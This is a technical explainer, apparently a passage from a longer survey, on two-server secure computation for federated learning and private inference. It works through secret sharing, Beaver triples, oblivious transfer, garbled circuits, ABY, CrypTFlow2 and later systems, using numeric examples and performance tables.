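These deployments assume a semi-honest server. Zhang and colleagues state that the protection also depends on a correctly implemented key exchange, and Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server could manipulate that exchange or add fake clients. Zhang and colleagues were already considering trusted hardware because it could let outsiders verify what the server does. Google now uses trusted hardware for Gboard.

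### What a server cannot do with only a sum

If client 3 is malicious and submits 15 instead of 2, the server receives a total of 27, which it would also get from three honest clients holding 9 each. It can't compare the three values, take their median or discard the outlier. It also can't check the weights in the average, so a client could claim to have far more data than it has.

*SAFELearning* (2021) notes that a client can therefore submit any erroneous parameters it likes. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the server can spot an obviously broken total and repeat the round with other clients, but concede that a client that merely doubled its values would be hard to notice. A client could prove cryptographically that its numbers lie within an agreed range, but Bonawitz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that even one such proof, using the best general-purpose techniques of the time, would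 take more resources than the whole protocol.

A carefully chosen update can also pass a range proof and still plant hidden behaviour in the model. Ma and colleagues considered strong guarantees against malicious inputs an open problem in 2023. To screen updates by their content, the server would need the result of comparing hidden values, which addition alone can't provide. Protocols that split each update between two servers can compute such comparisons.

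## Splitting updates between two servers: secret sharing and ABY

With two servers, a client no longer has to coordinate its masks with other clients. For each entry of its update, the client draws a random number, sends it to server B, and sends the entry minus that number to server A. Cryptographers call the two pieces shares and the method additive secret sharing. The shares add up to the entry, but each one on its own is equally likely to be any number, whatever the entry is.

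The table shows how this works for the three clients that hold 5, 7 and 2, again modulo 32.

| Client | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 20 | 26 |

All arithmetic is modulo 32. Client 1 draws 18 and computes 5 − 18 = −13, which is 19. Server A adds its shares and gets 52, which is 20, while server B gets 26. The servers exchange no messages until the end, when they swap totals and compute 20 + 26 = 46, which is 14.

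Each server can also multiply its shares by a public number. To count client 1 three times, working modulo 32, server A turns 19 into 25 and server B turns 18 into 22, which add up to 15. If the clients reveal how many examples they hold, the servers can apply the weights of federated averaging.

Dropouts need no recovery step. If client 3 disappears before sending its shares, each server adds up the other two clients' shares and gets 22, and 22 + 22 is 12 modulo 32. The servers must agree on which clients to include, and they should reveal only one total per round. If they revealed 12, and then 14 after client 3's shares arrived, anyone could subtract the two totals to find that client 3's value is 2.

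Sending two full-size shares would double the upload, from 4 megabytes to 8 for a million 32-bit entries. To avoid this, the client can generate server B's shares from a 16-byte seed, using the kind of pseudorandom generator that SecAgg uses for its masks. It sends server B only the seed, which server B expands into the same million numbers, and still sends server A 4 megabytes. Server B learns nothing about the update from the seed, because the client picks it independently of the update. Server A could learn something about the update only by breaking the generator.

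If the client and server B agree on a long-term key, the client doesn't have to send a new seed each time. *NFSA* (2026), a protocol with one server, uses this technique to split Shamir shares between the server and another client, so the server doesn't have to forward them.

### Multiplying with Beaver triples

Addition is enough for an average. To compute anything more complicated, such as the distance between two updates, the servers also have to multiply hidden numbers. They can't simply multiply their shares, because

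(x_A + x_B)(y_A + y_B) = x_A y_A + x_A y_B + x_B y_A + x_B y_B

and neither server has both factors of the two middle terms.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. The servers hold shares of all three, but neither knows the numbers themselves. Suppose they want to multiply x = 6 by y = 7 using a = 3, b = 5 and c = 15. The answer, 42, is too large for arithmetic modulo 32, so this example works modulo 64.

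| | x = 6 | y = 7 | a = 3 | b = 5 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 50 | 11 | 40 | 21 | 33 |
| Server B | 20 | 60 | 27 | 48 | 46 |

The servers first compute e = x − a and f = y − b. Server A's shares of these are 50 − 40 = 10 and 11 − 21 = 54, and server B's are 57 and 12. They exchange these shares and learn that e = 3 and f = 2. This reveals nothing about 6 and 7, because a and b are random and act as masks. Since x = e + a and y = f + b,

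xy = ef + f·a + e·b + c

Both servers now know e and f, so only a, b and c are still hidden, and the servers multiply these only by public numbers. Server A computes 2 × 40 + 3 × 21 + 33 = 176, which is 48 modulo 64. Server B computes 2 × 27 + 3 × 48 + 46 and adds ef = 6, which gives 250, or 58 modulo 64. These are shares of the product, because 48 + 58 = 106, which is 42 modulo 64.

Each multiplication uses up one triple. If the servers used the same a to hide 6 and later 10, the two values of e would be 3 and 7, and the difference would show that the second number was larger by 4.

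### Making triples with oblivious transfer

The servers can make the triples themselves with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender has two messages and a receiver has a bit that selects one of them. The receiver gets that message and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which message the receiver got.

One way to do this builds on the Diffie-Hellman exchange from the previous section, with base 5 and modulus 23. The sender picks the secret 6 and publishes 8. The receiver picks the secret 7, which gives 17. To get the first message, the receiver sends 17, and to get the second, it sends 17 × 8, which is 21. The sender can't tell which message the receiver chose, because either number could come from either choice. The sender computes one key from the number it received and another from that number divided by 8. If it received 21, the keys are 21⁶ = 18 and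 17⁶ = 12. It encrypts the first message with 18 and the second with 12. The receiver can compute 8⁷ = 12, but not 18, so it can read only the second message.

Suppose server A holds 3, server B holds 5, and they want shares of the product, 15. In binary, 5 is 101, with place values 4, 2 and 1. For each bit, server A draws a random number r and offers two messages, r for a bit of 0 and r plus 3 times the place value for a bit of 1.

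- For the bit worth 1, it draws 20 and offers 20 or 23. Server B's bit is 1, so it gets 23.
- For the bit worth 2, it draws 9 and offers 9 or 15. Server B's bit is 0, so it gets 9.
- For the bit worth 4, it draws 40 and offers 40 or 52. Server B's bit is 1, so it gets 52.

Server B adds up the numbers it received and gets 84, which is 20 modulo 64. Server A adds up its random numbers, gets 69, which is 5 modulo 64, and keeps −5, or 59 modulo 64. The shares 20 and 59 add up to 79, which is 15 modulo 64. In a real protocol, the servers would go through all six bits so that server A does not learn how large server B's number is. A triple requires two such products, one for each of the middle terms above.

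Oblivious transfer extension made this practical. It uses slow public-key cryptography for a small number of transfers, then fast symmetric cryptography to extend them to millions.

### Boolean sharing and garbled circuits

Additive shares are badly suited to comparing two numbers, because a comparison depends on the individual bits of the hidden numbers. Neither server can tell how large the hidden number 5 is from its own share, 19 or 18. Two other sharing methods operate on bits.

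Boolean sharing splits each bit with XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The number 6, or 110 in binary, could become 011 for server A and 101 for server B. The servers can compute the XOR of two hidden bits without communicating. To compute an AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, they use a Beaver triple made of bits and exchange a message. Any computation can be written as a circuit of XOR and AND gates. If one AND gate needs the result of another, the servers must finish the first exchange before starting the second, so the number of interactions grows with the depth of the circuit.

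Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, avoid this waiting. Server A writes the computation as a circuit and picks two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For every AND gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, and sends the four results to server B in shuffled order. Three of them contain the output key for 0, and one contains the key for 1. Server B has one key for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four. It gets an output key without learning which bit that key stands for, and uses it to decrypt the next gate.

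Server B also gets the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, in which server A offers both keys for each bit and server B picks one. Server B can then work through the whole circuit alone. Every AND gate requires its own encrypted table, which adds traffic and computation. *Advancing MPC* (Yalame, 2024) reports that the most efficient scheme uses nine AES operations per AND gate. XOR gates need no table if server A chooses the keys so that the two keys of every wire differ by the same secret number.

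### Mixing the three in ABY

*ABY* (Demmler, Schneider and Zohner, 2015) combines arithmetic, Boolean and Yao sharing in one framework, which is named after their initials. A programmer chooses the type of sharing for each step, and the servers convert the hidden values from one type to another as needed.

The table shows why this is useful. For each operation on 32-bit numbers, it lists the traffic needed beforehand and the approximate number of interactions after the inputs arrive. "Choose" means picking one of two hidden values according to a hidden bit.

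| Operation | Arithmetic | Boolean | Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 1,152 bytes, 1 interaction | 64,512 bytes, 32 interactions | 96,768 bytes, none |
| Compare | Not available | 2,848 bytes, 5 interactions | 1,536 bytes, none |
| Choose | Not available | 32 bytes, 1 interaction | 1,536 bytes, none |

Arithmetic sharing is by far the most efficient for multiplication, Yao sharing for comparison, and Boolean sharing for selecting between values. The servers can add arithmetic shares without communicating, but addition requires encrypted gates in Yao sharing and triples in Boolean sharing.

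The best choice also depends on the network. In a test between computers on the US east coast and in Japan, a message took 170 milliseconds, and each arithmetic multiplication took 237 milliseconds when the servers did them one after another. With Yao sharing, each took 1.3 milliseconds because the servers did not have to wait for messages. With 1,000 multiplications in parallel, the arithmetic time fell to 0.2 milliseconds each, about the same as for Yao. The servers can process many entries of a model update at once, so the delay matters less in federated learning than in a long chain of dependent calculations.

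### What a conversion costs

Converting from Yao to Boolean sharing needs no communication between the servers, because the final bits of the keys they hold are already a Boolean sharing. The two keys of a wire always end in different bits. For example, if server A's key for 0 ends in 1, the key for 1 ends in 0. If server B holds the key for 1, that key's final bit is 0, and 1 XOR 0 gives 1, the hidden bit.

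To convert from Boolean to arithmetic sharing, the servers run one oblivious transfer per bit, much as they do to make triples. The two messages in each transfer differ by the bit's place value. To convert from arithmetic to Yao sharing, the servers feed their two shares into a garbled circuit that adds them. If the shares of 5 are 19 and 18, the circuit adds them modulo 32 and outputs the keys for the bits of 5.

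Demmler and colleagues give the traffic in terms of ℓ, the number of bits in the value, and κ, the length of a cryptographic key. The third column uses ℓ = 32 and κ = 128.

| Conversion | Traffic in bits | For a 32-bit value | Messages after the inputs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao to Boolean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boolean or Yao to arithmetic | ℓκ + (ℓ² + ℓ)/2 | 4,624 | 2 |
| Boolean to Yao | 2ℓκ | 8,192 | 2 |
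| Arithmetic to Yao or Boolean | 6ℓκ | 24,576 | 2 |

On a local network, these conversions were fast enough to save time even for a single multiplication. Converting two Yao-shared numbers to arithmetic form, multiplying them and converting the result back took 76 microseconds of preparation and 183 microseconds afterwards, while multiplying them in Yao sharing took 1,003 and 970 microseconds.

Converting a model update of a million entries from arithmetic to Yao sharing would take about 3 gigabytes of communication for each client. A protocol that checks updates for poisoning should therefore do most of its work in arithmetic sharing and convert only a few results, such as one distance per client. If clients send their updates as Boolean shares, the servers have to convert every entry before they can add the updates. SeaFlame, a two-server protocol by Tang, Xu and colleagues, replaced Boolean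 with arithmetic sharing, which cut the number of oblivious transfers by a factor equal to the number of bits in each input.

One application that Demmler and colleagues tested has the same structure as a distance check. It compares a fingerprint or other biometric sample with 512 stored samples by computing 512 squared distances and finding the smallest. Using only Yao sharing, this took 2.55 seconds on a local network and sent 148 megabytes. Computing the distances in arithmetic sharing and the minimum in Yao sharing took 0.19 seconds and sent 5 megabytes. Using Boolean sharing instead of Yao for the minimum was about as fast locally, but it needed 101 messages instead of 8, so it took 26.4 seconds between the US and Japan, compared with 3.4 seconds with Yao. Model updates have far more entries than the four in each sample, which adds arithmetic work but does not change the number of distances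 to convert.

### Preprocessing and the online phase

Most of the work in ABY does not depend on the inputs, so the servers can make triples, run the oblivious transfers and send garbled circuits in a preprocessing phase (the ABY paper calls it the setup phase). They then finish quickly in the online phase, when the inputs arrive. In the fastest version of the biometric test between the US and Japan, preprocessing took 2.98 of the 3.42 seconds. In federated learning, the servers could do the preprocessing while the clients are training.

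Preprocessing adds to the total work, so a protocol with a very fast online phase may still take a lot of work to run every round. ABY's servers must also keep each garbled circuit in memory until they need it, which limits how large a computation they can run.

The servers can make the triples by oblivious transfer or by additively homomorphic encryption, in which one server multiplies numbers that the other has encrypted. Demmler and colleagues compared oblivious transfer with two such encryption schemes, Paillier and DGK, making 100,000 triples at a time. For 64-bit numbers on a local network, a triple took 27 microseconds with oblivious transfer, 2,005 with DGK and 4,957 with Paillier. But oblivious transfer used 2,568 bytes of traffic per triple, against 1,152 for DGK. Its speed advantage was smaller over the slow connection, though it was still 28 times as fast as DGK.

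### Two semi-honest servers

ABY's two parties can compute on data that others own. Demmler and colleagues describe how any number of input providers, such as those in auctions or surveys, can split their values between two servers, which compute on the shares and return shares of the result. Federated learning clients can do the same, with their updates as the inputs and the new model as the result.

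The guarantee assumes that both servers are semi-honest and do not collude. Demmler and colleagues argue that this is enough to protect against an administrator or a government agency that observes one server without changing its software.

A malicious server could change the result without the other server noticing. If server B reports 27 instead of 26 in the first example, the sum becomes 15. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) adds tags that let the participants check the total. A single server can then forge the result with a probability of at most one divided by the smaller of two moduli. But the proof assumes that no client colludes with either server, which is a strong assumption when anyone with a phone can take part.

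Protecting ABY itself against malicious servers was harder. Maliciously secure protocols already existed for arithmetic and for Boolean sharing, but in 2015 nobody knew how to convert efficiently between them. Cryptography also cannot stop one of two servers from ceasing to respond, which leaves the other with random numbers. *MPCLeague* (Suresh, 2021) gives this as the reason for keeping a two-party design semi-honest while protecting designs with three or four parties against one malicious party.

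### SAFELearn and federated averaging

*SAFELearn* (Fereidooni, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) applied two-party computation to federated averaging. (SAFELearning, mentioned in the previous section, is a different system.) Thomas Schneider, one of ABY's designers, was a co-author. Clients do no computationally heavy cryptography and interact with the servers only twice per round. The system tolerates dropouts and needs no trusted third party.

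Two servers running SAFELearn aggregated 500 models with more than 300,000 weights each in less than half a second. SecAgg's server needed at least 2 seconds on a single thread for 500 updates about a third of that size, and far longer when clients dropped out. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the two-server method should have its greatest advantage when many clients drop out.

With 32-bit entries, a model of 300,000 weights takes up 1.2 megabytes. In additive sharing with seeds, each client would upload that amount once, plus a 16-byte seed, so 500 clients would upload about 600 megabytes. The servers would then send each other one 1.2-megabyte sum, however many clients took part.

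General-purpose MPC software can generate much more traffic. In *SAFEFL*, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) connected the training library PyTorch to MP-SPDZ, a collection of MPC protocols, and measured federated averaging with 30 clients and a simple linear classifier. With two semi-honest servers, 50 rounds took 82 gigabytes of traffic and 0.38 hours on a fast local network, or about 1.6 gigabytes and 27 seconds per round. This was despite simplifying the average by giving every client the same weight.

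The servers can add shares without communicating, so addition can't account for this traffic, which probably comes from how the general-purpose software takes in the clients' shares and handles fixed-point numbers. Defending against a malicious server raised the traffic to 1,216 gigabytes and the time to 3.56 hours. The semi-honest version of a protocol with three servers, at most one of them corrupt, used 0.98 gigabytes of traffic and took 0.12 hours. A third server can therefore greatly reduce traffic and running time if three independent operators are available.

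### Cheaper multiplication in ABY2.0

In a Beaver multiplication, the servers exchange shares of both masked inputs, e and f. *ABY2.0* (Patra, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) halves this online traffic by changing what the servers store. For each secret value v, both servers know the masked value Δ = v + δ, but each holds only a share of the mask δ, so neither can work out v.

Take 6 × 7 again, with masks 3 and 5. Both servers already know the masked values 9 and 12, and during preprocessing they obtained shares of the masks and of their product, 15. Then

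6 × 7 = 9 × 12 − 9 × 5 − 12 × 3 + 15 = 108 − 45 − 36 + 15 = 42

Each product that has a hidden factor also has a public one, so each server can compute its share of 42 without communicating. The servers then add a new mask, say 10, and exchange shares of only one number, 52. For ℓ-bit values this takes 2ℓ bits instead of ABY's 4ℓ, with the same preprocessing traffic.

The gain is much larger for a scalar product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With ABY2.0, the servers can add up their shares first and exchange only the final masked total. For two updates with a million 64-bit entries, the servers exchange 32 megabytes in the online phase with ABY and 16 bytes with ABY2.0. They must still compute a separate product of masks for each entry during preprocessing. They must also know in advance which values they will multiply, which is not a problem in federated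 averaging because the calculation is the same every round.

Patra and colleagues also moved the oblivious transfers in the conversions into preprocessing. For example, converting a 32-bit value from Boolean to arithmetic sharing takes one interaction and 64 bits in the online phase, compared with two interactions and 528 bits in ABY, but needs 1,024 more bits of preprocessing. Converting from Yao to Boolean sharing, which needs no communication in ABY, now takes only one interaction and 32 bits online.

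Multiplying four numbers at once takes one interaction instead of the two needed to multiply them in pairs, but it raises preprocessing traffic from 6ℓ(κ + ℓ) to 22ℓ(κ + ℓ) bits. The team used gates with up to four inputs to reduce the online phase of a comparison to three interactions. CrypTFlow2 uses oblivious transfer in a different way to make comparisons more efficient overall.

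## Comparing hidden numbers: CrypTFlow2

CrypTFlow2 is a software framework for private inference. One party holds a trained model and another holds an input. The second party learns the model's prediction, and neither sees what the other holds. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) gives medical diagnosis as an important use. A patient could have a scan assessed without revealing it, and the company that trained the model could keep its weights secret. Later work reused the protocols for federated learning, where two servers can run them on client updates that they hold as shares.

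In private inference, each party protects its own secret, so neither party needs the non-collusion assumption that federated learning clients rely on. The security proof covers a semi-honest adversary that controls one of the two parties from the start. Rathee and colleagues leave malicious parties to future work. They also treat the model's architecture as public, and note that the number of bits CrypTFlow2 uses for each value leaks some information about the weights.

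### Why a server cannot see a sign

Two servers can add hidden numbers without exchanging a message, but they can't tell whether a hidden number is negative. In arithmetic modulo 32, the numbers 16 to 31 stand for −16 to −1, so the first of the five bits gives the sign. In the earlier example, server A's share of 5 was 19 and server B's was 18. If the hidden number were −5, which is stored as 27, server A could still hold 19, and server B would then hold 8.

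As Pentyala and colleagues explain, the sign depends on whether adding the lower bits of the two shares produces a carry, and neither server has both sets of bits. The servers could convert their shares to Boolean form and work out the carry one bit at a time, but this takes about as many interactions as there are bits. Faster circuits need fewer interactions but send more data. CrypTFlow2 instead finds the carry by comparing two numbers, one known to each server.

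### Comparing 105 with 108

Suppose server A knows x = 105 and server B knows y = 108, and they want to find out whether x is less than y without revealing either number. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. In CrypTFlow2, each server receives only an XOR share of the answer, so neither learns the result.

In hexadecimal the numbers are 0x69 and 0x6C. Each digit is a block of four bits, so server A has the blocks 6 and 9, and server B has 6 and 12. The first number is smaller if its upper block is smaller, or if the upper blocks are equal and its lower block is smaller. Writing [ ] for a bit that is 1 when the statement inside is true,

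[x < y] = [x₁ < y₁] XOR ([x₁ = y₁] AND [x₀ < y₀])

where x₁ and y₁ are the upper blocks and x₀ and y₀ the lower ones. XOR works here because the upper blocks can't be both unequal and equal.

For each of the three tests, server A writes a table with 16 entries, one for each possible value of server B's block. In the test of the lower blocks, for example, entry k is 1 if 9 < k. Server A then draws a random bit and XORs it with every entry. Server B fetches the entry for its own block using a version of oblivious transfer that offers 16 messages instead of two. Server B learns nothing about the other 15 entries, and server A doesn't learn which entry was fetched.

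| Test | Entries that are 1 before masking | Server A's random bit | Entry server B receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 < 6 (upper blocks) | 7 to 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 = 6 (upper blocks) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 < 12 (lower blocks) | 10 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, server A's random bit and the entry server B received are XOR shares of the result. The servers now need the AND of the last two results, for which they use a Beaver triple of bits, say d = 1, e = 0 and f = d AND e = 0. They exchange masked shares and learn u = 1 XOR d = 0 and v = 1 XOR e = 1. The product follows from the same formula as for ordinary numbers, with XOR in place of addition:

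uv XOR ue XOR vd XOR f = 0 XOR 0 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 1

The servers compute this on their shares of d, e and f, so the answer also stays split between them. Each server then XORs in its share of the first test's result, which was 0. The final result is 1, so 105 is less than 108.

A 32-bit number has eight blocks of four bits. The servers look up all eight at once, then merge neighbouring blocks in pairs, which gives four results, then two, then one. At each merge they also check whether the two numbers' merged blocks are equal, because the next merge uses that result. The lookups take two interactions and the three rounds of merging take one each, so a comparison takes five.

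Splitting the numbers into blocks keeps the tables small. A single table for 32-bit numbers would have about 4.3 billion entries, whereas eight blocks need 128 entries in total for each kind of test. Larger blocks make the tree shallower but the tables longer.

### What one comparison costs

Rathee and colleagues reduced traffic in three ways. Server B uses the same block to look up "less than" and "equal", so one table can hold both answers. With a 128-bit security level, this cuts the traffic for a 4-bit block from 544 bits to 288. At most merges the two AND operations share an input, so the servers can generate the two triples together, at 136 bits each instead of 144. The result doesn't depend on whether the lowest blocks are equal, so the servers skip that test at every level of the tree.

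*Secure and Efficient $L^p$-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025), which builds on the same comparison protocol, counts 2 × (ℓ/m − 1) AND operations to compare ℓ-bit numbers split into m-bit blocks. For 32-bit numbers and 4-bit blocks, that is 14 operations. Skipping the unnecessary equality tests reduces this to 11.

Comparing 105 with 108 would take 708 bits of traffic: 288 for the upper blocks, 272 for the lower blocks and 148 for the AND. For 32-bit numbers the total is 3,844 bits, compared with 16,384 for a garbled circuit. With 7-bit blocks it falls to 2,930 bits, but each full table has 128 entries and takes 129 AES encryptions to prepare, each with a new key, compared with 17 for a 4-bit block. Rathee and colleagues found that 4-bit blocks were faster on both a local and a transatlantic network. The 4-bit blocks required about 30% more data to be sent but about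 a third of the computation.

### The sign of a shared number, and ReLU

To find the sign of a hidden number, each server separates the first bit of its share from the rest. Let x_A and x_B be the remaining bits, read as numbers. Adding them produces a carry if x_A + x_B is at least 2^(ℓ−1), which is the same as

2^(ℓ−1) − 1 − x_A < x_B

Server A can compute the left side and server B already has the right side, so one comparison gives them shares of the carry. With ℓ = 5, server A enters 15 − x_A into this comparison. The sign bit is the XOR of the carry and the first bits of the two servers' shares.

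| Hidden number | Server A's share | Server B's share | First bits | Comparison | Carry | Sign bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 18 | 1 and 1 | 12 < 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 19 | 8 | 1 and 0 | 12 < 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 25 | 0 and 1 | 3 < 9 | 1 | 0 |

Neural networks use signs mainly to compute ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with zero. The servers flip the sign bit to get a bit c that is 1 if the number should stay, and then multiply the number by c without learning c. In the first row of the table, for example, the shares of c could be 1 for server A and 0 for server B.

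Server A draws a random number, say 4, and offers server B two messages, 19 − 4 = 15 and 0 − 4 = 28. It orders them according to its share of c, so that server B, choosing with its own share, receives 15 if c is 1 and 28 if c is 0. Here c is 1, so server B receives 15. The servers then swap roles. Server B draws 10 and server A receives 18 − 10 = 8. Server A adds 4 and 8 to get 12, and server B adds 10 and 15 to get 25. These are the new shares of 5 in the last row of the table. If c had been 0, the new shares would have been shares of zero.

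For a 32-bit ReLU, the comparison takes 2,914 bits of communication with 7-bit blocks and the two transfers take 384, for a total of 3,298. The transfers can run in parallel and add two interactions, bringing the total to seven. A garbled circuit needs 32,256 bits and two interactions.

### Exact truncation

Fixed-point multiplication also requires comparisons, because it doubles the number of fractional bits. With three fractional bits, 0.625 is stored as 5 and 0.25 as 2. Their product, 10, is in sixty-fourths instead of eighths, so the servers have to divide it by 8. The correct result, rounded down, is 1, which represents 0.125.

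The obvious shortcut is for each server to divide its own share. Suppose the shares of 10 are 19 and 23, which stand for −13 and −9. Dividing each by 8 and rounding down gives −2 and −2, a total of −4, which decodes to −0.5. Two separate errors cause this:

- The shares add up to −22, which equals 10 only after adding the modulus, 32. Neither server's division allows for this, so the total is too small by 32/8 = 4.
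- Dividing 19 by 8 leaves a remainder of 3, and dividing 23 leaves 7. Together the remainders make 10, which contains another 8, so the total is too small by 1.

Adding 4 and 1 to −4 gives the correct answer, 1. In CrypTFlow2 the servers compute both corrections without revealing them. The first depends on the sign of the hidden number and the signs of the two shares. The servers obtain the hidden sign as described above, then use a single oblivious transfer with four messages to turn the three signs into shares of the correction. The second correction comes from another small comparison. Server A enters 7 − 3 = 4, server B enters 7, and since 4 < 7 the correction is 1. For 32-bit numbers and a division by 2^12, the servers exchange 4,310 bits, compared with 24,064 for a garbled circuit.

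Many earlier systems used a version of the shortcut and accepted its errors. The result is often off by one in the last bit, and occasionally a larger error makes it completely wrong. The probability of this larger error is roughly the size of the hidden number divided by the modulus, so designers made it rare by using a very large modulus. CrypTFlow, the predecessor of CrypTFlow2, needed 64-bit numbers for this reason. With exact truncation, 32 bits were enough for two of the three large image classifiers that Rathee and colleagues tested, and 37 for the third. Shorter numbers make every other operation more efficient, which offsets some of the overhead of the corrections.

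Exactness also makes testing easier. The secure computation matches the ordinary one bit for bit, so developers can measure a model's accuracy without running any cryptography. But an application may not need exact results. Pentyala and colleagues used the shortcut with 64-bit numbers, and their drug-screening predictions matched the ordinary model's to within 0.02%.

### CrypTFlow2 against garbled circuits

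The table gives the published performance figures for 32-bit values. Average pooling replaces a block of numbers, here 49, with their mean, which requires dividing by a number that is not a power of two.

| Operation | CrypTFlow2, bits | Interactions | Garbled circuit, bits | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 4-bit blocks | 3,844 | 5 | 16,384 | 2 |
| Comparison, 7-bit blocks | 2,930 | 5 | 16,384 | 2 |
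| ReLU | 3,298 | 7 | 32,256 | 2 |
| Average pooling | 5,570 | 10 | 302,336 | 2 |

CrypTFlow2 sends less data than garbled circuits do but makes the servers wait for each other more often. For one ReLU between Europe and the United States, where a message and its reply took 80 milliseconds, waiting would take about 0.3 seconds with CrypTFlow2 and 0.1 seconds with a garbled circuit. But the servers can process a whole layer at once, so they wait seven times however many ReLUs it contains. In the networks that Rathee and colleagues tested, layers had between about 8,000 and a million ReLUs, and CrypTFlow2 was 2 to 25 times as fast as garbled circuits, with the largest gains on the largest layers. For all the ReLUs in ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, CrypTFlow2 took 16.4 seconds instead of 136.5 on a local network, and 69.4 seconds instead of 1,285 across the Atlantic.

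A federated learning server that compares only one score per client runs far fewer comparisons, so its choice between the two methods depends more on the delay between the servers than these results suggest.

### Two ways to compute linear layers

Besides ReLU, a neural network has linear layers, which multiply the previous layer's output by the weights and account for most of the arithmetic. CrypTFlow2 can do these multiplications in two ways.

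With oblivious transfer, the model's owner multiplies its weights by the other party's shares one bit at a time, as the servers do when they make Beaver triples. This needs little computation, but the traffic grows with the square of the number of bits. With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its share and sends it to the model's owner. The owner multiplies the encrypted share by the weights and returns an encrypted share of the result. The traffic then depends on the size of the layer's input and output, not on the number of multiplications, but the computation is much heavier and the modulus has to be prime. A prime modulus makes the sign harder to find, which increases the communication for a 32-bit ReLU to 5,288 bits and nine interactions.

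Rathee and colleagues ran both versions on three classifiers for full-size photographs. The times below are for one image. A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.

| Model | Method for linear layers | Local network | Transatlantic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Oblivious transfer | 44 s | 294 s | 26 GiB |
| SqueezeNet | Homomorphic encryption | 59 s | 157 s | 5 GiB |
| DenseNet121 | Oblivious transfer | 371 s | 2,258 s | 217 GiB |
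| DenseNet121 | Homomorphic encryption | 463 s | 1,125 s | 36 GiB |
| ResNet50 | Oblivious transfer | 619 s | 3,612 s | 371 GiB |
| ResNet50 | Homomorphic encryption | 546 s | 936 s | 32 GiB |

Homomorphic encryption was always faster across the Atlantic, where bandwidth was the bottleneck. On the local network, oblivious transfer was faster for the two models that used 32-bit numbers but slower for ResNet50, which needed 37 bits.

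These were the first secure two-party predictions on networks of this size, but the traffic was still impractical for routine use. *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference* (Ganesan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), also from Microsoft Research, used CrypTFlow2 with oblivious transfer to read a chest X-ray with DenseNet-121, which took almost 3 terabytes of traffic. The image was larger than in the earlier test, but that explains only about a doubling of the traffic. Longer numbers probably account for much of the rest, because the 1.2 kilobytes reported for each multiplication is consistent with values of around 60 bits.

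In the four models that Ganesan and colleagues profiled, linear layers caused at least 96% of the traffic. Earlier research had concentrated on ReLU, which accounted for most of the traffic when systems used garbled circuits and small images. Ganesan and colleagues instead redesigned the model to use fewer multiplications and more additions. One version cut the traffic more than thirtyfold, to under 100 gigabytes, but its AUC, a measure of how well a model separates positive from negative cases, fell by 0.02 from about 0.888.

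Federated averaging avoids most of this cost, but a check that requires distances between hidden updates does not.

### Faster linear layers: Cheetah and Jaguar

Homomorphic encryption has improved a great deal since 2020. Cheetah, a 2022 system, arranges the encrypted values so that the server can skip some of the slowest operations, and uses a more efficient form of oblivious transfer for ReLU. Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Jaguar* that Cheetah spent 97 of 121 seconds on convolutions, the main kind of linear layer in an image model, when running ResNet-50 on a local network.

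Jeong and colleagues' Jaguar system uses a power of two as the encryption modulus. Encryption libraries normally use primes, which allow a fast method for multiplying polynomials but make every reduction slow. With a power of two, a computer can reduce a number by dropping its upper bits. The team showed that convolutions need only multiplications by single numbers, shifts and additions, so the server does not need the fast polynomial method.

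With a power of two, truncation also adds almost no overhead. The server shifts the encrypted result to the right before splitting it into shares. The shift introduces small errors, but decryption rounds them away along with the encryption's usual noise, as long as the noise stays below a proved limit. The parties therefore don't need a separate truncation protocol, and they can run ReLU on shorter numbers. For ResNet-50, this halved the combined traffic for ReLU and truncation.

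On three image classifiers, Jaguar was 2.07 to 3.72 times as fast as Cheetah, which sent 1.16 to 1.76 times as much data. Jeong and colleagues ran these tests with the processor's vector instructions switched off, so the advantage might differ on a fully optimised system. The method applies to a linear layer whose weights one party knows, so a federated learning protocol would have to be arranged differently to use it on two hidden updates.

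### Comparisons with fewer interactions

CrypTFlow2's comparison protocol has stayed in use longer than its linear layers. According to Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2026), in *TAMI-MPC*, it has become a standard component of leading systems for private inference. Its weakness is its tree structure, in which each level has to wait for the one below. In their tests of ResNet-50 with Cheetah, the nonlinear operations took about nine times as long on a weak device and a slow network as in a moderate setting.

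TAMI-MPC replaces the tree with a single interaction. To multiply three hidden bits, the servers mask each one with a random bit, exchange the masked bits, and multiply out the expression. Every term is then a product of public bits and random masks, and the servers already hold shares of all the products of masks. Multiplying n bits this way requires up to 2ⁿ − 1 products of masks, which would take a lot of communication to prepare with oblivious transfer. Li and colleagues therefore put trusted hardware with the same random seed at both servers, so each can generate its shares without communicating.

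The result was up to 4.86 times as fast as the leading framework on ResNet-50, though part of the gain came from a custom accelerator. The trusted hardware works only in preprocessing and never receives the parties' inputs, so the inputs stay hidden even if someone breaks into it during the online phase. An attacker who read the hardware during preprocessing would be more dangerous, because the masks could reveal the values they hide.

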